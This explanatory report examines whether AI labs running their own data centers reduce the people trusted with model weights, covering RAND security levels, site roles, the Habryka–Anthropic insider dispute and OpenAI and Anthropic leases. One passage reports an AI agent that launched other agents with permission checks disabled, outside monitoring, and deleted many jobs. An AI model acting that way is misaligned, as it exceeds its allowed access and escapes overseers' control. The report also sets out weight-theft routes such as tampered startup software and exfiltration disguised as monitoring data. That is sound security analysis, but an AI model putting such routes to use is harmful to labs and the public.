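# Does running its own data centers reduce the number of people an AI lab must trust with its model weights?

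## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. AI labs, the companies that build the largest models, mostly train and serve them in data centers run by other companies, whose staff and software may be able to access the weights. One proposed remedy is a lab-controlled site, meaning a data center where the lab decides who enters, who administers the machines and how the network connects to the outside, regardless of who owns the building. The argument is that the lab would then have fewer people to trust. Whether this is true depends on who those people are and what each of them could do.

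### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A large model is stored as files containing terabytes of numbers, called weights, which chips combine with whatever a user types. Training sets these numbers and is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research nonprofit RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model at that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, but that is a much smaller secret and it may be possible to work it out from the weights.

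A lab also can't control how a stolen copy is used. Labs monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse some requests. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author explains that the monitoring covers only the lab's own service and that a thief can train the refusals away.

An outside attacker who wants the model weights has to find software flaws and get through one defense after another, while an employee is already past several of them. RAND puts insiders in the same class of attacker as professional crime syndicates, partly because the defender has to assume that the first defenses have failed against both. Recruiting an employee is easier than films suggest. According to RAND, a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to what the target already believes. An employee who wants the lab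 to be more open might agree to help a supposed journalist report on what the model can do. The recruiter asks for small favors first, and can threaten to report the employee once they have broken a few rules.

Impersonation does not require recruiting an insider. A thief who steals an administrator's login, or gets past the front desk by posing as a cleaner, gains whatever access the real person has.

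Experts consulted for RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), rated such human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of resources. However, they were judging the theft of research ideas, which can leak in a conversation. Model weights can run to a terabyte, too much for anyone to memorize and repeat.

### Who is at the site, and who can reach the weights

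Several companies may share the work at one site. The building's owner provides the shell, the power and cooling, and often the guards. The operator's staff run the machines day to day, installing servers, replacing failed parts and applying updates. The tenant is the customer whose programs run there, in this case the lab. The hardware maker supplies the chips and servers, their firmware (low-level software) and sometimes repair engineers. One company can fill several of these roles. A big cloud provider may own the building, run the machines and design some of the chips. A lab that rents an empty hall and runs its own servers there is both tenant and operator.

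The operator's most powerful tool is the management plane, the systems that install, configure, monitor and repair servers. These systems often have more power over a server than its users do, so an administrator who never enters the building can matter more than a technician standing beside the rack. The hardware maker has influence through firmware, and according to Nevo, AI chip firmware usually went unaudited in 2024. RAND advises labs that face threats from insiders or organized crime to handle guarding themselves or hire a high-end security firm, rather than leave it to the building's owner.

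A trusted party is any person, organization or tool that could copy the weights, or help to, if it became dishonest or came under someone else's control. "Trusted" means that the lab relies on the party, whether or not it has good reason to. "Insider" is narrower and means a person whose job gives them access to the site or its systems. An insider may work for the lab, the operator or a contractor, and much of the argument depends on which one.

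Authorized access is permission to use the weights, which a person can have without the practical ability to reach them, and vice versa. Chatbot users, for example, have permission to use the weights in a very restricted way but cannot copy the file. A repair technician may have no such permission and still work on a machine with the weights in its memory. RAND holds that physical access to a machine usually leads to access to its data. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because an intruder can plant a device that records a password or key when a legitimate user next logs in. Good design can make that much harder, but how much harder depends on the machine.

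A lab can give people outside it permission to access its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that it kept the weights of its most capable models within OpenAI and its technology partner, Microsoft, and let third parties use those models through an online interface. OpenAI also used Microsoft's data centers.

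### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of weight theft now uses the scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at labs and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. These range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop. The requirements below come from RAND, and the rough size of each attack comes from Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

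| Level | Attackers | Size of one attack | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A standard cloud data center; access only for relevant groups of staff |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a watch on every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | For a syndicate, dozens of people and up to $1 million | Few storage locations; caps on how many people have access; no access for third-party services |
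| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's administrator while the chip processes it. It can support split custody, in which one organization holds the machines and another holds the keys, so neither can read the weights alone.

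RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, guessed in the talk *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the scale in July 2026, under the name "weight security levels".

RAND advises labs to first gather scattered copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, since a lab cannot control access to files it has lost track of, and then to cut the number of people with permission to read them. For SL3, it suggests caps of 100 people who may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously, but acknowledged that many of them needed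 it for their jobs.

Because of that need, RAND also wants labs to limit what people with access can do. One method is an outbound bandwidth limit, which caps how fast data can leave the network so that copying the weights out takes too long to go unnoticed. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. A thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, so RAND tells labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. Another method is a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in or witness a sensitive action.

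The experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people trusted with the weights. Some were sure that no model is secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

These recommendations do not include building a data center. RAND's first two levels allow standard cloud providers' data centers. The third also allows a cloud if the network is used only for sensitive data, no other customers use the machines, and no third-party service has access to the weights. People who argue for lab-controlled sites accept RAND's point about people and add a claim about who runs the data center.

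### The argument in premises

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Everyone able to reach the weights adds to the risk of theft.
2. At a rented site, this includes the operator's people and tools.
3. Direct control by the lab removes them.
4. The people who replace them are fewer, better vetted or better watched.
5. So the risk of theft falls.

The first two premises are hard to reject outright. An operator can design its systems to limit what its own staff can do, which weakens premise 2, but someone at the operator still has to build and maintain those limits. The dispute is mostly about premises 3 and 4.

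Premise 3 depends on which parts of the operation the lab takes over. If a lab buys a building but hires the previous operator to run the machines, it must still trust that operator's staff. Even a lab that runs everything itself buys chips from the same maker, with the same firmware, and needs someone to open servers when they fail.

Premise 4 concerns the replacements. Servers need the same care whoever owns them, so the lab must find people to provide it, and the lab may have little experience running data centers. RAND thinks that small and medium-sized organizations are probably better off relying on large, established security platforms than on their own systems, and that only very well-resourced organizations gain much by adding custom defenses. But an operator's employees answer to the operator, which may serve many customers and may even build competing models. A lab that employs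 the staff itself can decide how to screen them and how closely to watch them without having to negotiate this in a contract.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that no other route to the weights gets easier in the meantime. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A lab that stops relying on fifty outside technicians but then falls behind on software updates could end up easier to steal from.

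### Why the number of people is an imperfect measure

The best-known case for premise 1 is a calculation from Nevo's interview. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the lab's chief executive is 98 percent confident that any given one of them won't leak. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent (Nevo said 37), so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent.

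More generally, if each person *i* has a probability pᵢ of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and when the probabilities are small this is close to their sum. Adding a person never lowers the figure, which is all that premise 1 needs. But the number of people settles the matter only if the probabilities are about equal, and at a data center they are nothing like equal. Take 200 outside technicians, each with a 0.01 percent chance of stealing the weights. Together they pose a risk of about 2 percent. Replace them with 20 administrators at 0.5 percent each and the risk is about 9.5 percent. The list is a tenth as long and the danger nearly five times as great. These figures are invented, but nothing about them is absurd if the technicians could only get near the machines and the administrators hold the keys.

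The differences come partly from access and partly from motive. To steal the weights, a guard who can open a door still needs help from someone who can read a disk, whereas a storage administrator may need no one. A researcher knows what the files are worth and may have strong views about who should have them. A technician who looks after racks for a dozen customers may not know which rack holds the model unless someone recruiting them for a theft tells them.

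Supervision can reduce the risk without changing the list of people a lab must trust. Suppose that theft in Nevo's example took two people acting together. The chance of a leak would drop from 64 percent to 26 percent, even if any two dishonest employees among the 50 could find each other and together get past every check. The 26 percent figure also assumes that each employee's dishonesty is independent of the others', so it is too low if one recruiter works on a whole team. The prospect of getting caught can also deter theft, which is why RAND recommends that labs tell employees that all their interactions with the weights are monitored.

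A headcount works worst for tools, because it counts a widely used program as one trusted party, the same as a night guard. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders tampered with the updates of a program that companies use to manage their networks. About 18,000 organizations installed the altered software, and the intruders planted further malware in more than 200 of them.

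## Who can reach the weights at a site run by another company

At a rented site, the weights exist in at least two copies. One stays in storage, usually encrypted. The servers load another into the memory of their AI chips whenever the model runs, and anyone who can read that memory can read the weights unless the site uses confidential computing. The weights also cross the site's network on their way from storage to the chips. Few people can reach all three places, and many would need help to reach any of them.

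### Roles at the site

The roles below are typical of a large operator. Job titles vary, and at a small site one person may do several of these jobs.

| Role | What they can reach | What normally stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Doors, badge systems, camera footage | No login on any server; cameras and colleagues |
| Cleaners | Offices and corridors, sometimes the server halls | Escorts; locked racks |
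| Facility engineers | Power, cooling and the server halls | Work orders; locked racks; no login |
| Technicians who swap parts | Open servers, disks and cables | Disk encryption; repair tickets for one machine at a time; checks on parts leaving the site |
| Administrators of the management plane, firmware and provisioning (server setup) | The firmware and startup software of every server, from a distance | Review by a colleague; signed software; logs |
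| Identity and key staff | The systems that decide who gets a decryption key | Tamper-resistant key hardware; a two-person rule |
| Support engineers | Logs, memory snapshots and, with permission, running machines | Customer approval; short, recorded sessions |
| Subcontractors | Whatever the job they fill can reach | Escorts; their own employer's vetting |
| Executives | Nothing directly, but they have authority over everyone above | The need for other people to carry out the order; the law |

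Guards and cleaners can help a thief by letting someone in or planting a small device. Facility engineers are easier to overlook. They have good reason to be in a server hall at night, and they often work for the building's owner. If the operator rents the building, the lab may have no contract with the engineers' employer.

Technicians handle the hardware that holds the weights, but stealing a part usually doesn't give them a usable copy. A stolen disk holds encrypted data, chip memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and one server may hold only part of a large model. A technician can do more harm by installing something, such as a device that reads the traffic between components or a replacement part that has been tampered with.

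Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer that stays on when the main one is off. Through it, an administrator of the management plane can restart the server, replace its firmware and choose the software it starts from. A dishonest administrator could alter that startup software and wait for a routine restart. The lab's programs would then start on top of the altered software, prove their identity, receive the decryption key and load the weights as usual. The altered software could then copy the weights from memory, possibly without the lab noticing. The standard defense is to have each server check a digital signature on its startup software, and to release keys only to servers that can prove they passed. This makes the attack much harder, but the lab still has to trust whoever signs the software.

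Staff who run the identity and key systems may be able to get the weights without access to the servers. The identity system establishes which person or program is making a request, and the key system releases decryption keys on that basis. Someone who can create a false identity, or give a real one extra permissions, could have the storage system deliver the weights, and the request would be logged as valid. Operators often keep keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them. This prevents anyone from copying the keys, but someone who can change the rules for using them could still misuse them.

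Support engineers work on a customer's machines when something has gone wrong, which is also when the customer is most willing to relax its rules. A snapshot of a crashed program's memory may contain pieces of the weights, and it can be attached to a support ticket that many people can open.

Subcontractors can fill almost any of these jobs, and the lab may know neither their names nor who vetted them. An incident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates how distant from a lab such people can be. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The key let them use several models for about two weeks, including one that Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations. They did not reach any weights,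 and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Executives at the operator normally have no login on any server, but they have authority over the people who do and over the rules that keep those people's powers separate. A two-person rule gives little protection if one manager can instruct both people.

### Software that acts on many machines

Compromising an operator's deployment tool can matter much more than bribing a technician. A technician has to visit servers one at a time, in front of cameras, while the tool can install software on thousands of them at once, and the servers accept its instructions automatically. A thief who takes over the tool can do the same from another country. The single entry "deployment tool" also stands for many people, including the tool's developers, everyone who can approve a change to it, and anyone who has stolen one of their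 logins. If the operator bought the tool, as the victims of the SolarWinds attack had, some of those people work for a supplier that the lab has never dealt with.

Monitoring tools give a thief an extra advantage because their job is to send data elsewhere, so their outgoing traffic looks normal. They also run on each server with enough permissions to measure it. If a compromised tool disguised the weights as measurements and sent one megabyte an hour from each of 1,000 servers, it would send a gigabyte an hour in total, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in about six weeks. A compressed or partial copy a tenth of that size, which RAND tells labs to plan for, would take just over four days. An outbound bandwidth limit has to apply to the site's total, since a limit on each server might not stop so little traffic.

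A lab's own controls may not restrict the operator's staff or tools. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ten notable controls on its weights, several of which apply to its own people. For instance, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain them. An operator's administrator who works through the management plane may not have to pass these checks. Anthropic also uses the cloud's built-in policy tools to prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside its own perimeter, so it relies on the operator's software to enforce a rule that must also restrict the operator's staff.

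For the rest, Anthropic relies on requirements for its partners. It reported in May 2025 that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insider threats, code review by more than one person, logging, and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. These requirements are sensible, and several match the safeguards in the table. But Anthropic listed them by type of control and did not specify which of the operator's jobs each one covers. For example, "insider threat protections" could refer to safeguards for a firmware administrator or for a night guard, and those jobs need very different safeguards.

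A newer kind of tool to list is the AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. The incident happened on the lab's side, but an operator that gives agents administrative work takes on the same risk.

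### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments

In November 2025, a public argument about Anthropic depended on which of these people count as insiders. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks from AI. In version 2.2, then in force, Anthropic committed to making some of its models "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, as part of a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees".

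A footnote to "internal employees" limited Anthropic's promise of strong controls to basic insiders, which it defined as people without access to systems that process model weights. The promise excluded sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was unlikely to be keeping the security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three companies hosted Claude's weights in what appeared to be ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, its employees could alter entry records, or direct traffic meant for a new server to a different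 machine, and so get almost unlimited physical access to a server holding the weights. A competent team could then read the weights from memory. Habryka criticized Anthropic for promising something it wasn't doing, but did not call it reckless.

Some of these steps have better support than others. Habryka inferred from the regions where the clouds sold access to Claude that the weights were at many sites. Anthropic has since listed all three companies' clouds among the places where it serves its main models. He was guessing when he wrote that Anthropic probably had no cameras or tamper-proof entry records of its own there. Commenters objected most to the claim that a team could read the weights from memory. One pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to keep its own staff out of customers' data. Another said that Habryka had not identified a weakness in the existing controls,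 and that these companies also run data centers for top-secret American government work. Habryka replied that Claude mostly ran in normal data centers. He cited conversations with security specialists and a paper in which Anthropic set out protections that he thought most data centers lacked, but he did not demonstrate an attack.

Habryka also thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur, told him that even this made little sense, because getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain and could put executives in prison. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is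 10 percent. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft is worthwhile unless getting caught would cost more than 30 percent of it. The calculation leaves out prison, and its chance of getting caught may be much too low, because several people would probably have to cooperate and any of them could report the theft.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extended the ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, without exception. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether that meant none of the three companies could extract the weights, even if senior executives were behind the attempt. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed Habryka's concern. The two answers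 are compatible because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop every attacker.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. He also defended counting some of a partner's staff as insiders. He argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against for similar reasons whoever employs them, and that a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted.

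Habryka objected to the broad definition because he estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others who had read the policy had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and that the definition probably covered more people inside Anthropic than outside it.

Karnofsky was counting people with permission to use the weights, while Habryka was counting those who could physically or digitally reach a machine that processes them. The footnote's wording was closer to Habryka's meaning, since it referred to access to systems and did not mention authorization. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been reading it as authorized access and, even after asking colleagues, did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way. Neither man gave a breakdown by role or site, so the figure of 2,000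 to 3,000 is only a rough guess at how many people the definition could include. Habryka later wrote of hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both opportunity and motive.

In his clarification, Karnofsky also now counted a partner's employees among the people Anthropic had promised to stop, if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details. Habryka took the clarification to mean that the promise also covered most of the partners' executives, because they presumably had no authorized access either.

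An Amazon technician might be able to open a server running Claude but have no permission to use the weights. If "insider" means Anthropic's own staff, as Habryka read it, the technician is an outsider whom Anthropic promised to stop. If it means anyone with access to the systems, the technician is a sophisticated insider whom Anthropic did not promise to stop. On Karnofsky's later reading, the promise covers the technician again. The technician can do the same things in each case, so a useful list has to begin with what each person or tool can reach. It can then record their employer, whether they have authorized access, what stops them, and whether anyone has promised to stop them.

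### How Anthropic's policy treats partners' staff now

During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the point. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 but left out the definition of "insider." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, also lacks a definition and has no specific rule for the staff of cloud partners. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, so its commitments about a partner's technicians depend on what those protections already covered.

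Anthropic indirectly addresses access to weights at sites run by other companies in a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers be able to withstand even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". The suggested controls would apply to employees and contractors, including the company's chief executive. The phrase "other insiders" could include a data center operator's administrators, but the controls seem designed for people whom the developer can supervise. Anthropic adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models as well as hosting Claude, so under such a regime a lab could stop treating a rival that runs its servers as a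 possible thief, though it would still have to consider the rival's individual employees.

Outside the policy, Anthropic still used the old definition in its February 2026 risk report, three months after the dispute. The report defined sophisticated insiders as insiders with access to systems that process weights, without specifying whether a partner's staff could be among them. It left sophisticated insiders out of scope because defending against them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had yet achieved. Anthropic had given different reasons when it excluded them in May 2025, in what it called a minor revision to a footnote. Its main argument then was that theft was not the most likely way for large numbers of people to get an unguarded model. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not much affect the risk.

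The May 2025 reasoning relies partly on the group being small and made up of employees, so it is weaker for a rented site if the group includes a few thousand people at other companies. The later explanation holds for a group of any size, but it leaves open the possibility that a determined person with access to the right systems might succeed.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that no leading AI developer could yet protect its weights against them, according to ai.rud.is. It also expected the weights to become harder to protect as it added computing capacity at providers whose security was at different stages of development. Habryka had similarly argued in his post that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. A lab that serves one model from three clouds must account for three sets of guards, administrators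 and deployment tools, and a thief can target the weakest set.

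## Who leaves the list when a lab owns, leases or operates the site

A lab has roughly three options if it wants more control than an ordinary cloud contract gives. It can lease a whole site that another firm operates, lease only the building and run the machines itself, or own the building and run everything in it.

The table shows what happens to each role at a rented site under these arrangements. "Kept" means an outside company's employee still does the job under contract, though the company may change. "Replaced" means the lab hires its own person or picks its own tool. "Removed" means the job disappears.

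| Role | Lab leases, another firm operates | Lab leases the building, runs the machines | Lab owns and runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Kept | Kept, unless the lease lets the lab bring its own | Replaced |
| Cleaners | Kept | Kept, perhaps only outside the server halls | Replaced |
| Facility engineers | Kept | Kept | Replaced |
| Technicians who swap parts | Kept | Replaced | Replaced |
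| Administrators of the management plane, firmware and provisioning | Kept | Replaced | Replaced |
| Identity and key staff | Replaced, if the lab runs its own login and key systems | Replaced | Replaced |
| Deployment and monitoring tools | Kept | Replaced | Replaced |
| The operator's support engineers | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Subcontractors | Kept | Kept for work on the building | Kept where the lab chooses to use them |
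| Outside executives | Kept | The operator's removed, the landlord's kept | Removed |

This is the usual division of work, but a contract can change it. For example, a lab that owns its building may still hire a security firm, in which case the guards are outsiders.

Very few jobs leave the list when a lab takes over the machines. The operator's support engineers and executives do, since they were on it only because the operator and its customer were separate companies. Someone still has to do all the other work, so when a lab says that direct control removes the operator's people, it mostly means that the lab will hire the people who do that work.

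The table also suggests that running the machines matters more than owning the building. A lab that takes over the machines no longer depends on outside administrators, who can remotely change the startup software of every server. If it then buys the building, the main change is who employs the guards, cleaners and facility engineers, none of whom has a login. A lease can sometimes let the lab use its own guards or require escorts for engineers.

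Leasing a site that another firm operates changes the least, but it still helps. If the lab is the only customer, nobody needs to enter the server hall to fix another customer's machine. The lab can also run its own login and key systems instead of the cloud provider's. But the operator's administrators could still tamper with a server before it requests a key.

### Suppliers that stay in every arrangement

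Even a lab that owns everything at its data centers has to buy the hardware. Google comes close to making its own, since it designs AI chips called TPUs and trained its Gemini 3 model entirely on them. But *TPUv7*, an analysis of Google's chip business by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), reports that Google gets these chips through another company, Broadcom, so Broadcom and the factories that make the chips stay on Google's list.

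A hardware maker's influence continues after delivery because firmware needs updates. Servers that check digital signatures will accept anything the maker has signed, including a malicious update signed by a dishonest employee or with a stolen key. A lab that uses several kinds of chip has to trust several makers. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Global Data Center Hub's reading of the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Anthropic also commits to buildings before it commits to chips, so when it signs a lease, it may not yet know whose firmware it will have to trust there.

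Repair vendors are hard to remove from the list because parts fail constantly at a large site. Makers often want faulty parts back under warranty, or send their own engineers to inspect them. A lab can refuse both by destroying failed disks, paying for new ones and having its own technicians do the work. Those technicians would still fit the maker's parts and run the maker's diagnostic software.

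Construction firms normally finish before the weights arrive, but they could leave behind an extra cable in a wall, which is easiest to hide during construction. At a very large campus, builders may stay for years after the first machines start running. OpenAI expects construction of a campus it is leasing in Ohio to continue through 2032, while the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should open in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). If so, some of the project's 35,000 construction workers could spend about four years near running machines. The lab or the operator would have to fence off the finished halls and check who enters them.

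Utilities have the least access of any of these suppliers. An electricity company can't read a server's memory, but it can cut the power, and when the servers restart, any altered startup software takes effect. Its crews may also need to enter the grounds. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's planned facilities will have gas-fired generators on site. The people who run them would work next to the servers, and whether they belong on the list depends on how well fences and doors separate them from the servers.

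### OpenAI's sites in Texas and Ohio

OpenAI tried to build its own data centers. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion building program, with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's staff then toured the United States looking for sites. The plan failed because lenders would have charged OpenAI a large premium, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by the news site The Information. Lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease.

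OpenAI had hoped that a site in Milam County, Texas, would be the first it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. They reached a compromise in January 2026, but published accounts differ on who will operate the site. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had chosen SB Energy, a SoftBank company, to "build and operate" the 1.2-gigawatt site, which OpenAI would lease. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that SoftBank would own and develop the data center while OpenAI would "design and operate it".

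OpenAI's statement is the better evidence, because OpenAI is a party to the deal and the statement names the site. "Operate" may also mean different things in the two accounts, either keeping the power and cooling going or administering the servers. SB Energy develops data centers and energy projects, and the announcement did not specify who would administer the servers. Milam County belongs in the middle column of the table if SB Energy looks after the building and OpenAI administers the servers. If SB Energy does both, the site belongs in the first column, and SB Energy's administrators could reach whatever OpenAI runs there. Someone would need to see the contract to know which arrangement applies.

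OpenAI did get control of the design, which covers how the chips are grouped and connected, the cooling, the rack layout and the power supply, according to Tom's Hardware. Control of the design can help security, since a lab can, for instance, choose chips that support confidential computing or keep the cooling equipment out of the server halls. But it doesn't determine who gets a badge once the site is open. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention any say over SB Energy's hiring or over who may enter the site.

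OpenAI gave speed, cost and scale as its reasons. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the arrangement "a fast, reliable way to scale compute". The announcement did not present it as a way to protect model weights.

OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 for an Ohio campus that SB Energy will own and operate, according to SiliconANGLE. The deal belongs in the first column unless the contract lets OpenAI run the servers. OpenAI expects the site to need 2,500 long-term maintenance workers, most of whom would presumably work for SB Energy or its contractors. Nvidia's chief executive argued for the project on the grounds of computing capacity and better economics.

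Nvidia will supply the chips in Ohio and is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, the operator. The stake doesn't give Nvidia's employees a login or a badge, but a lab that counts on SB Energy to check Nvidia's work would be relying on a company that Nvidia would partly own.

A deal made for financial reasons can also put a company on the list. OpenAI had planned to get computing capacity in Narvik, Norway, directly from Nscale, the British company that developed the site. Microsoft took over the lease instead, and OpenAI will rent the capacity from Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nscale still looks after the building, OpenAI will have to trust two companies there rather than one.

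### Anthropic's leased sites

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York, built with the cloud company Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described it as the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic signed the deal itself, but it did not plan to do most of the work at the sites.

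Patel and colleagues describe who would do what for the first 400,000 TPUs that Anthropic was buying. Broadcom would sell finished racks to Anthropic. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which both began as cryptocurrency miners, would supply the buildings and power. Fluidstack would set up and cable the machines, run them hard to expose early failures, and test whether they were fit to accept. It would also provide "remote hands", technicians who do physical work on a distant customer's instructions.

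At these sites, Anthropic no longer has to trust Google's technicians and administrators, but it must trust Fluidstack and a landlord instead. Google still designs the chips, and Broadcom still supplies them. The landlords were attractive because they already had electricity, which is scarce, but they may have little experience guarding secrets. Fluidstack's job is more sensitive because its staff handle every server before the weights are loaded, which is a good time to install altered firmware. The same company then tests the servers, and acceptance tests look for faults, so they might miss deliberate tampering. Anthropic could check the firmware itself before loading any weights, but it did not discuss such details in its announcement.

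The table's first column fits this arrangement best, though not perfectly. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic hands off the management of physical servers, but this doesn't establish whether Anthropic's engineers control the management plane. If they do, Fluidstack's technicians could open a server but might have no login on it.

Fluidstack (2025) put the number of permanent jobs at about 800, but neither it nor Anthropic stated who would employ these people. If most of them work for Fluidstack and the landlords, they are outsiders working at the site, as they would be at a cloud provider's data center.

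Anthropic's stated reasons for wanting the sites were efficiency for its own workloads, growing demand for Claude, and the speed at which Fluidstack could deliver power. It did not cite security.

In June 2026, Anthropic was reportedly pursuing plans to lease and operate its own data centers. It had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements totaling over a gigawatt, according to Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relayed a story by The Information. Google might have guaranteed the rent. Anthropic did not immediately comment. If Anthropic ran the machines at those sites, they would belong in the middle column, and outside technicians and administrators would come off the list there.

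The prospectus that followed in October described a more modest program, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic leases chips and hosts them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it, and that the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. The first of these facilities opened in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, likewise reports that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers. The prospectus is the better guide because it is later than the June story and comes from Anthropic. Anthropic may have changed its plans, or the June story may have used "operate" loosely. Anthropic may also run a few sites itself.

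A deal with the investment firms Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, came between the two. In August 2026 they and Anthropic set up Theseus Infrastructure, which GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own, to "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, described the deal as primarily a way to finance data centers and only secondarily a building program, because Anthropic will rent the sites rather than own, build or fund them. Macquarie gave demand for computing capacity as the reason for the deal. It named Theseus as operator but, like OpenAI in its announcement about Milam County, did not distinguish between operating the building and operating the servers. Macquarie also called Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which leaves room for other tenants, although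 Dina understood the sites to be for Anthropic alone.

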